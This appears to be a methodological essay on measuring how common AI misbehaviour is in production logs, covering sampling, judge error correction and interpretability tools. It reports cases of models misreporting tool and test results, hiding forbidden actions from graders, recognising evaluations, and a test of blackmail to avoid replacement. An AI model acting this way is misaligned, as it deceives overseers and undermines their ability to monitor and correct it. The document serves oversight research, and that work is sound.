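Nobody seems to have compared Clio, Docent or LLM-driven feature discovery with SAE features on the same texts. A fair test would plant a known number of faults in a copy of a production log and give each method the same amount of compute, including the compute used to build the index, and the same number of reviewer hours. The reviewer wouldn't know what the faults were. The planted-correlation test comes closest, but its texts were deliberately odd, and the people judging the results had planted the correlations.

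## Estimating how widespread a behaviour is

Suppose a search for false test reports flags 20,000 of the 10 million traces in a log. It would be easy to announce that the behaviour occurs in 0.2% of traces, but some of those 20,000 traces contain honest reports, and some false reports are among the 9.98 million traces that the search passed over. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the search flags. Together they turn a count of hits into a count of cases:

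real cases = flagged traces × precision / recall

If precision is 30% and recall is 75%, the 20,000 hits mean 8,000 cases. The team can measure precision by reading a sample of the hits. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on cases that nobody has found.

### Cases, populations and units

The team has to write down what counts as a case before anyone reads a trace. For example, the assistant may have run half the tests and reported that all passed, or written that the tests "should pass" without running any. Reasonable people will classify these differently, and how they are classified can change the conclusion.

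In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to grade ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Two of these categories could cover a false test report. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of claiming to have completed a task without doing so rose from 256.0 to 259.1 per 100,000 assistant turns, while the rate of misstating a tool's output or inventing a tool result rose from 65.0 to 206.8. A team that tracked only the first category would have seen little change.

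Those rates come from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They exclude business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So they don't measure how often Codex misreports tests.

Finally, the team has to choose a unit. Suppose the log does contain 8,000 false reports, each in a different trace and from a different user. With invented totals for the rest of the log, all of these statements are true:

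| Unit | Number in the log | Share with a false report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant messages | 100 million | 0.008% |
| Traces | 10 million | 0.08% |
| Users | 500,000 | 1.6% |
| Traces that report a test result | 400,000 | 2% |

The share of test reports is probably the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe the assistant. The share of users is more useful for deciding whom to notify, but is the easiest to get wrong. If the 8,000 cases were concentrated among 1,000 users, only 0.2% of users would be affected, and a random sample of traces wouldn't show that concentration. To measure the share of users affected, the team has to sample users and check all of each user's traces.

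OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives real figures by user and by message:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, since one concerning message is enough to count a user. The two suicide figures aren't quite comparable, though, because OpenAI counted only explicit indicators of planning or intent for users, but also included implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts short of intent for messages. The share of users also depends on the period measured, and would be higher over a month than over a week. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people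 twice.

The gap was wider in a fault described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server, which made the responses worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

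These figures are compatible because people who use a coding tool send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user would need only about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But the misroutings weren't independent. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later ones in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had a far higher share of their requests misrouted than average.

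### From hits to an estimate

To measure precision, the team reads 400 traces drawn at random from the 20,000 flagged. Reading the 400 highest-ranked traces instead would greatly overstate precision. If 120 of the sampled traces show the behaviour, precision is about 30%, and the flagged traces contain about 6,000 cases, with a 95% interval from 5,100 to 6,900.

Next, the team draws 5,000 of the unflagged traces at random and finds one false report. Each sampled trace represents about 2,000 unflagged traces, so this case raises the estimate by about 2,000, to 8,000.

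But the estimate rests on one case, so the 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 50 to 11,000. The search may have caught anywhere from about a third of all cases to 99% of them.

| Traces | Read | Real | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 flagged | 400 | 120 | 6,000 | 5,100 to 6,900 |
| 9,980,000 unflagged | 5,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 50 to 11,000 |

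The missed cases therefore account for nearly all of the uncertainty. Reading another 400 flagged traces would narrow the margin on the 6,000 from about 900 either way to about 640, which hardly matters when the estimate of missed cases could be off by 9,000. People tend to read more flagged traces anyway, because reading thousands of traces with nothing wrong in them is less rewarding. Reading the 5,000 unflagged traces would take one person about four weeks at two minutes each.

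### When the sample contains no cases

If the true number of missed cases is 2,000, the team had more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in those 5,000 traces. They might then have wrongly concluded that the search had caught everything.

If a share r of the unflagged traces are real cases, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

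r = 3/n

If the team reads 5,000 unflagged traces and finds no cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three, or about 6,000 of the 9.98 million unflagged traces. The team therefore can't rule out that the search missed half of the cases.

The rule also holds only if the reader recognises every case in the sample. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they audited about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out anything more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations, whereas the rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000. Neither bound is low enough to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, as they acknowledge.

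### Reading by score band

A search gives every trace a score, and the team can use the scores to spend its reading time better. A trace just below the cutoff is more likely to be a real case than one near the bottom, but a random sample of unflagged traces consists almost entirely of traces near the bottom. The alternative is to divide the log into score bands, sample each band separately and add up the estimates. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If band h has N(h) traces, and the team reads n(h) of them and finds k(h) real cases, the estimate is

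total cases = Σ N(h) × k(h) / n(h)

Suppose the team puts the 180,000 traces just below the cutoff in a band of their own and spreads the same 5,000 readings over the two unflagged bands:

| Band | Traces | Read | Real | Estimated cases | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 20,000 | 400 | 120 | 6,000 | 5,100 to 6,900 |
| Just below the cutoff | 180,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,620 | 700 to 3,100 |
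| The rest | 9,800,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | up to 7,400 |

The team now has nine missed cases to study instead of one. If three-quarters of the 2,000 missed cases lie just below the cutoff, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 2,000 to about 1,200. The team would have to read about 13,000 traces, sampled at random from all unflagged traces, to get the same accuracy.

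The bottom band is still a problem because it is so large that a single case found there would add 2,450 to the estimated total, and dividing up the 5,000 readings differently won't change that much. The number of traces to read in a band should generally be proportional to N(h) √(p(1 − p)), where N(h) is the number of traces in the band and p is the team's best guess at the share that are real cases. In the bottom band p is tiny, but N(h) is so large that most of the readings should still go there.

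Bands can be based on more than a single score. If several of the nine missed cases were in Portuguese, for example, or if a keyword search would have caught several, the team could move all traces of that kind into a separate band and sample it more heavily. It should then draw a fresh sample, because the traces that helped define the band would overstate how many cases it contains.

For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose the same approach of sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the biased sampling.

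### Correcting for known error rates

The team may not want to repeat all this reading every month. If it knows the search's error rates from earlier work, it can estimate the number of cases from the flagged rate alone. This takes two quantities. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of traces *without* the behaviour that the search correctly leaves unflagged. If the true prevalence is θ, the share of traces that the search flags is

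flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the real cases and the second the false alarms. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.2% and the sensitivity is 75%. The result depends almost entirely on the second decimal place of the specificity:

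| Specificity | Estimated cases in 10 million traces |
| --- | --- |
| 99.8% | 0 |
| 99.86% | 8,000 |
| 99.9% | 13,000 |

False alarms alone would account for all 20,000 hits at a specificity of 99.8%, but for only half of them at 99.9%. These specificities differ by one false alarm per thousand honest traces, so a team that has checked only a few hundred honest traces can't tell which is right. To measure a specificity of 99.86% to within 0.02 percentage points, the team would have to check about 140,000 honest traces, and the estimate could still be anywhere from about 5,300 to 10,700 cases.

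Real calibration sets, the human-labelled examples from which researchers estimate these error rates, are often much smaller. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 negative examples, of which the classifier got 91 right, for a specificity of 96.8%. It sets the corrected rate to zero when the classifier flags less than 3.2% of cases, since false alarms could account for all of those flags. That is fine for estimating how often two reviewers raise similar points, but it would be useless for a behaviour that occurs in 0.08% of traces.

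The correction itself is sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for benchmark scores, where the true rate may be 30% or 70% and a specificity that is off by a tenth of a point makes little difference. They also show which way the uncorrected figure errs. It is too high whenever the true rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

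For the example search, this threshold is about 0.56%. A rare behaviour is nearly always below that threshold, so a raw count of hits will usually overstate how common it is. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The flagged rate also puts a lower bound on specificity, because false alarms can't outnumber flagged traces. A search that flags 0.2% of traces has a specificity of at least about 99.8%. One grader found GPT-5.4 writing that it was in an evaluation in only 2.2 of every 100,000 turns, so its specificity on that traffic must have been above 99.99%. Nearly all of those flagged turns could still be false alarms.

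### Letting a judge do the reading

So far, people have read all the sampled traces. An LLM judge could read far more traces, but its errors would affect the estimate, much more in some bands than in others.

A respectable judge might have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of every 100 flagged traces, 30 are real cases. The judge would catch 27 of them and wrongly accept an average of 3.5 of the 70 honest traces, so the measured rate would be 30.5%. The team would estimate 6,100 cases among the flagged traces instead of 6,000, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would remove that error. Among the unflagged traces, which contain 2,000 real cases, the same judge would wrongly accept about 5%, or roughly 500,000 traces.

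A judge can still be very useful in the lower bands if a person checks everything it accepts. Suppose a stricter judge has a specificity of 99.9% and still catches 90% of real cases. It reads 500,000 of the unflagged traces, which contain about 100 real cases, and accepts 90 of those along with 500 honest traces. A person reads these 590 traces and keeps the 90. Dividing by 90% to correct for the judge's misses and scaling up to all the unflagged traces gives about 2,000 missed cases, with an interval from about 1,600 to 2,500. The judge reads 2.5 billion tokens, or 5% of the log, but the person reads about a tenth as many traces as before and gets a far better estimate.

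This estimate depends on the judge's 90% catch rate. The team probably measured that rate on cases its search had already found, and cases the search missed may also be harder for the judge to catch. If the judge catches only 45% of all cases, the true number is 4,000. The team can test this by planting hard cases, such as false reports in other languages, among the traces the judge reads.

Human readers make mistakes too. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. It is easier to tell whether a test command ran, but people will still disagree on borderline cases, so it helps to have two people label some of the same traces. They should label the traces before seeing the judge's answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which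 would have biased people towards agreeing with it.

The intervals in these examples are too narrow if many of the cases come from one customer's automated job. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a similar problem, because many of its pairs of review comments came from the same paper. It therefore resampled whole papers with replacement 10,000 times. Each time, it also varied the sensitivity and specificity within their likely error and recalculated the corrected rate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A team could resample whole customers in the same way.

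### When it began

With an estimate of the total, the team can ask when the behaviour started. Plotting hits by week is the obvious way, but false alarms hide much of the change. Suppose the 10 million traces cover ten weeks, a million in each, and the search produces 1,400 false alarms every week. If the behaviour began in week seven and the search catches 1,500 real cases a week from then on, the plot shows this:

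| | Hits per week | Real cases among them | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | 1,400 | 0 | 0% |
| Weeks 7 to 10 | 2,900 | 1,500 | 52% |

A new problem has appeared, but because the hits roughly double, it looks as if an existing one had become worse. The team can tell by measuring precision separately for each week. Of its 400 randomly chosen hits, about 168 would come from the first six weeks, and none of them would be real. By the rule of three, all the hits from those weeks contain at most about 150 real cases.

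The earliest confirmed case shows only that the behaviour had begun by then. To narrow down when it started, the team can read more of the hits from the preceding days and compare the dates with a record of all changes, including those to the model, system prompts, tools and server settings.

User complaints are a poor guide to when a fault began. Anthropic's routing error began on 5 August 2025. Some users complained in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump to that change. Someone who dated the fault by the jump in complaints would have been more than three weeks late, and would have looked for its cause among the wrong changes.

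### Versions, products and languages

Anthropic was also dealing with three separate faults at once:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Other companies' platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Slightly affected |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Unaffected |
| Errors in selecting the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Unaffected |

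Together, the reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Misrouting rates also varied between platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's privacy controls made the problem harder to investigate by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar episode in which three changes to Claude Code affected different models on different dates. One of them, an instruction to write less, reduced code quality from 16 to 20 April.

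A team should therefore break its estimate down by version, product and date before assuming a single cause. Each part needs its own sample. If 5% of the 400 flagged traces are in Portuguese, the team has only 20 of them, and if six of those show the behaviour, precision in Portuguese could be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Recall can also differ between parts of the log. Suppose false reports are equally common in English and Portuguese, but the search catches 80% of the English ones and 40% of the Portuguese ones. False reports will then appear half as common in Portuguese. To correct this, the team has to sample unflagged Portuguese traces too.

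The same difficulty arises when a judge is used to compare model versions. Suppose the old version makes 1,000 false reports per million traces and the new one makes 1,200. The new version's false reports are more plausible, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. Ignoring false alarms, the judge finds 800 per million for the old version and 600 for the new one. If the team corrects both counts using the old sensitivity of 80%, it gets 1,000 and 750, and would conclude that the behaviour had become less common when it had actually become 20% more common.

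This has happened on real data, though not on logs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A perfect judge would score 1 and a guessing judge 0. In one subject, using a single calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before using the same rates for both.

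He gets more stable results from another method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. It needs labels for each model, and Lee and colleagues object that it can become biased if the labelled examples don't resemble the data under study. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.08% of traces, both methods need labels concentrated where the cases are.

Rates also vary while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly rates during each model's deployment with the change from one model to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the typical category, and the change between models was larger only for the categories that moved most. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A team that compares the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake an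 ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new version. If both versions serve users at the same time during a gradual rollout, comparing them within the same week avoids much of the problem.

### Triggers

A behaviour may occur mostly under one condition, and finding that condition can narrow the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. The increase became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. Responses using this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

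Both percentages are necessary. If the setting that produced two-thirds of the mentions had also produced two-thirds of the responses, mentions would have been equally common with and without it. In fact, a mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. Teams often sample only cases of the behaviour, which lets them estimate the share that occurred under a given condition. They also need to count how common that condition is in the whole log.

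A strong association doesn't show that removing the condition will end the behaviour. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but rose again with GPT-5.5, which had never offered it. OpenAI traced the behaviour to a training reward that favoured such words. The reward applied only under the Nerdy personality, but the behaviour had spread to responses without it.

For the coding assistant, the condition might be a missing software package. The team can take the traces in which the user asked for tests and compare how often false reports occur with and without a missing package. It can then rerun some affected tasks with the package installed. If the false reports stop, the missing package was part of the cause.

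### Replaying prompts on an older model

An increase after a release may come from the new model or from its users' tasks. To measure each part, the team can give this month's prompts to the old model. With invented rates, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Prompts | Where the responses come from | False reports per 100,000 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Earlier | Production log | 40 |
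| New | Current | Production log | 80 |
| Old | Current | Replay | 60 |
| New | Current | Replay | 80 |

On current prompts, the old model's rate rises from 40 to 60, so the change in what users ask accounts for 20 of the extra 40 reports, and the change of model accounts for the other 20. The last row shows whether the replay is realistic. If the new model produced only 50 false reports in replay instead of 80, something about the replay would be suppressing the behaviour, and the team couldn't compare the replay results with the production log.

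The split can depend on the order of the comparison. If the new model made 45 false reports per 100,000 on the *earlier* prompts, changing the model first would add 5, and then changing the prompts would add 35. The new model would then be worse mainly on the new kinds of task. The replays also have to be large. With 100,000 responses from each model, a gap between 60 and 80 could easily be due to chance, whereas 400,000 from each would be enough.

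Williams and colleagues used such replays to forecast how a new model would behave before its release. They took real conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast rates correlated strongly with those OpenAI later measured in production (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, but it was better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

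The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to prompts from its own deployment, as in the last row of the table. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the production system. The change in prompts alone would not have made the forecast for any category wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A team that skips this check could attribute a 20-fold difference to its users or its model when the replay software caused it.

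To replay agents whose files and websites had since changed, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. When the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a third model could distinguish real sessions from simulated ones no better than chance. When the simulator lacked these resources, the third model mistook simulated sessions for real ones only 11.6% of the time.

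For false test reports, the most important of these is the code as it was at the time. If the replay can't run the tests, the old model may fail to run them for a reason unrelated to its honesty, and the team will count false reports that the replay caused.

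## What published investigations have done with internal concepts

In most published investigations, someone found a strange transcript by reading text, and researchers then looked inside the model to work out what caused it. To count similar transcripts, they ran filters, classifiers and LLM judges on the text.

Very few published investigations have searched customer traffic by internal concept. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and Rakuten's detector for personal data run on users' messages, but each detects one thing chosen in advance. Anthropic measured an internal concept on randomly selected customer conversations while studying Claude Opus 4.6, but only as a control for results from evaluations. No company seems to have published a case in which it searched its customers' logs this way, found a fault nobody had suspected and established how widespread it was.

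### Turning an activation into text

The Opus 4.6 study used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a few short paragraphs of plain English, whereas an SAE can only describe it with features from a fixed list.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes an explanation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and outputs a vector. If h is the activation, z the explanation and ĥ the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

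‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

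This objective does not require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during the later training. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

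Because the explanations are plain text, a team can search them for keywords, cluster them or give them to an LLM judge. But an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 5,000-token trace would take 2.5 million tokens. Even at 50 activations per trace, a log of ten million traces would need 250 billion generated tokens, five times as many as a judge would have to read to go through the whole log once. NLAs are therefore better suited to a random sample, or to traces already found by a search that uses less compute.

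In one test, an NLA led to an explanation that an SAE missed. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score AI responses, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Even with an NLA, agents usually failed to find the motive, although Anthropic had deliberately trained it into the model.

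### What the Opus 4.6 audit diagnosed

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early training checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

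Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the explanations for language names. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data of this kind. This supports their explanation well, but only retraining without the data would show that it was the cause.

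The second problem is much closer to the false test report. An automated audit had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In the case the researchers examined, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

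The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote, not that it had planned to deceive.

To check this account, they built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91", active while the model was still reading the problem, contributed more to the output than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. Two quite different methods therefore agree about the early calculation. The graph gives weaker support to the claim that the model registered a discrepancy, and that claim rests mostly on the explanations.

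A text search could have found this transcript, because the tool record and the final message contradict each other. The activations helped explain why the model had ignored the tool. A developer who knows that the model trusts its own arithmetic too much can work on that. Without this explanation, they might have spent weeks looking for a fault in how the model reads tool output. Neither case study estimates how often the behaviour occurred.

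### Test awareness that never reached the text

The study tried to estimate a rate only for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. The researchers worried that a model might recognise safety tests and behave better in them than in real use, without ever writing that it had recognised them. They examined seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had an LLM judge decide whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its explanations did.

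They compared the results with internal sessions of Claude Code, and with conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API whose users had allowed training on their data. They picked some of the customer conversations at random and others because Anthropic's systems had flagged them as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations were a harder control because they can look a lot like safety tests.

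| Transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness in the explanations |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The same was true of seven of the ten evaluations that exceeded 5% by this measure.

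Because a transcript counts if the judge accepts just one of its 50 explanations, the measure is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts one explanation in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly count about 5% of transcripts. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on a respectable 97%, but the sample is far too small to rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. The customer conversations are more reassuring. If the judge counted fewer than 1% of them, it wrongly accepted at most about one explanation in 5,000 on that traffic. It may well make more mistakes on benchmarks, where it has to distinguish a reference to the test itself from a description of a question that is merely formatted like a test.

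The researchers treat the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor. The two transcripts behind that figure were conversations about designing evaluations, so it was reasonable for the explanations to mention evaluation. But with two cases out of 50, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored 6% or 7% isn't clearly above the noise floor.

No one can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness moved as expected when they changed the conditions. They computed a trait direction for test awareness from two matched prompts, only one of which mentioned testing. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations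 to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure can also be too low. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, written awareness was more common than awareness in the explanations. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, of which only a small part mentioned the test. If a sign of awareness covers 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 22% chance of including any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced explanations that didn't mention it. They recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions, and don't claim that a score of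 20% means the model expected a test 20% of the time.

They also report that the NLA explanations contained invented details at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. One explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. A reader can check a quotation against the transcript, but the transcript can't confirm a claim about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation did not contain.

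### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used SAE features as well as NLAs in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The card describes rare episodes in which earlier versions of the model took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to cover it up. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had registered the deception, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

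The researchers already had the episodes when they looked at the features, so they used the features to interpret the episodes, not to find them in a log. A concealment feature might also be active only because the text is about hiding something, so interpreting its activity requires a comparison with harmless transcripts that have similar content.

In a related case, the same audit used NLAs on a training transcript. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used" in its script with the value "True". Its written output did not mention a grader, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

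Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this kind of behaviour in Opus 4.6 with a toy problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers took the explanation of an activation in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect, so the explanation reflected something that influenced the answer. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

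The published rates of misbehaviour for Mythos Preview came from a monitoring pipeline, not from features. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, lists attempts to get round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%. These rates count only what the monitors caught, so they depend on the monitors' recall. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model three days after publication to clarify that it had tested one key component of the monitoring system against deliberate evasion, not the full system.

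### From active features to contributing ones

A feature can be active without affecting what the model writes. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025) addresses this problem. In earlier work, OpenAI compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked the features whose activity changed most, and tested each by strengthening or weakening it. The features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and the comparison requires two models.

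The later method compares good and bad completions from a single model. For each feature, it estimates the contribution to a completion roughly as

contribution = aᵢ × gᵢ

where aᵢ is the feature's strength and gᵢ measures how much a small change in that strength would alter the probability of the completion. Suppose a "software" feature has a strength of 3 and a g of 0.01, and an "unsupported claim" feature has a strength of 0.8 and a g of 0.5. The first is far more active, but it contributes only 0.03, compared with 0.4 for the second. (These numbers are invented.) The method ranks features by how much their contributions differ between the good and bad completions.

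OpenAI applied this method to two problems, broadly misaligned answers and excessive validation of users' beliefs. The same feature, related to provocative content, ranked first in both. The researchers changed the feature's strength to check whether it affected the model's answers. These were prepared experiments, so they don't measure how common either problem is in real use.

A team that has confirmed some test reports are false could choose features the same way, but only if it has the deployed model, because a reader model's features did not contribute to the reports.

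### Screening 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's largest published search began after Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026.

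That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic explains in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The judge was never given the missing runs, so a better judge wouldn't have helped.

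Anthropic then cast a much wider net:

| Stage | Method | Transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting population | Red-team work, many non-cyber evaluations, reinforcement learning, subagent logs and more | About 481 million |
| First scan | Search for signs of internet access, such as public web and IP addresses | 9.2 million flagged |
| Second scan | Review of the flagged transcripts by Claude | The four known incidents, and no others as severe |

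The first scan removed 98% of the transcripts by checking for outside addresses rather than for misconduct. This was sensible because a model can't attack an outside system without contacting it, and addresses are recognisable in text. The scan needed no activations. The sources that Anthropic names are all internal, so the search provides little evidence about customer traffic.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence about recall. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would be a better test of the first scan, although it would probably contain no incidents this rare.

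### What the activations added

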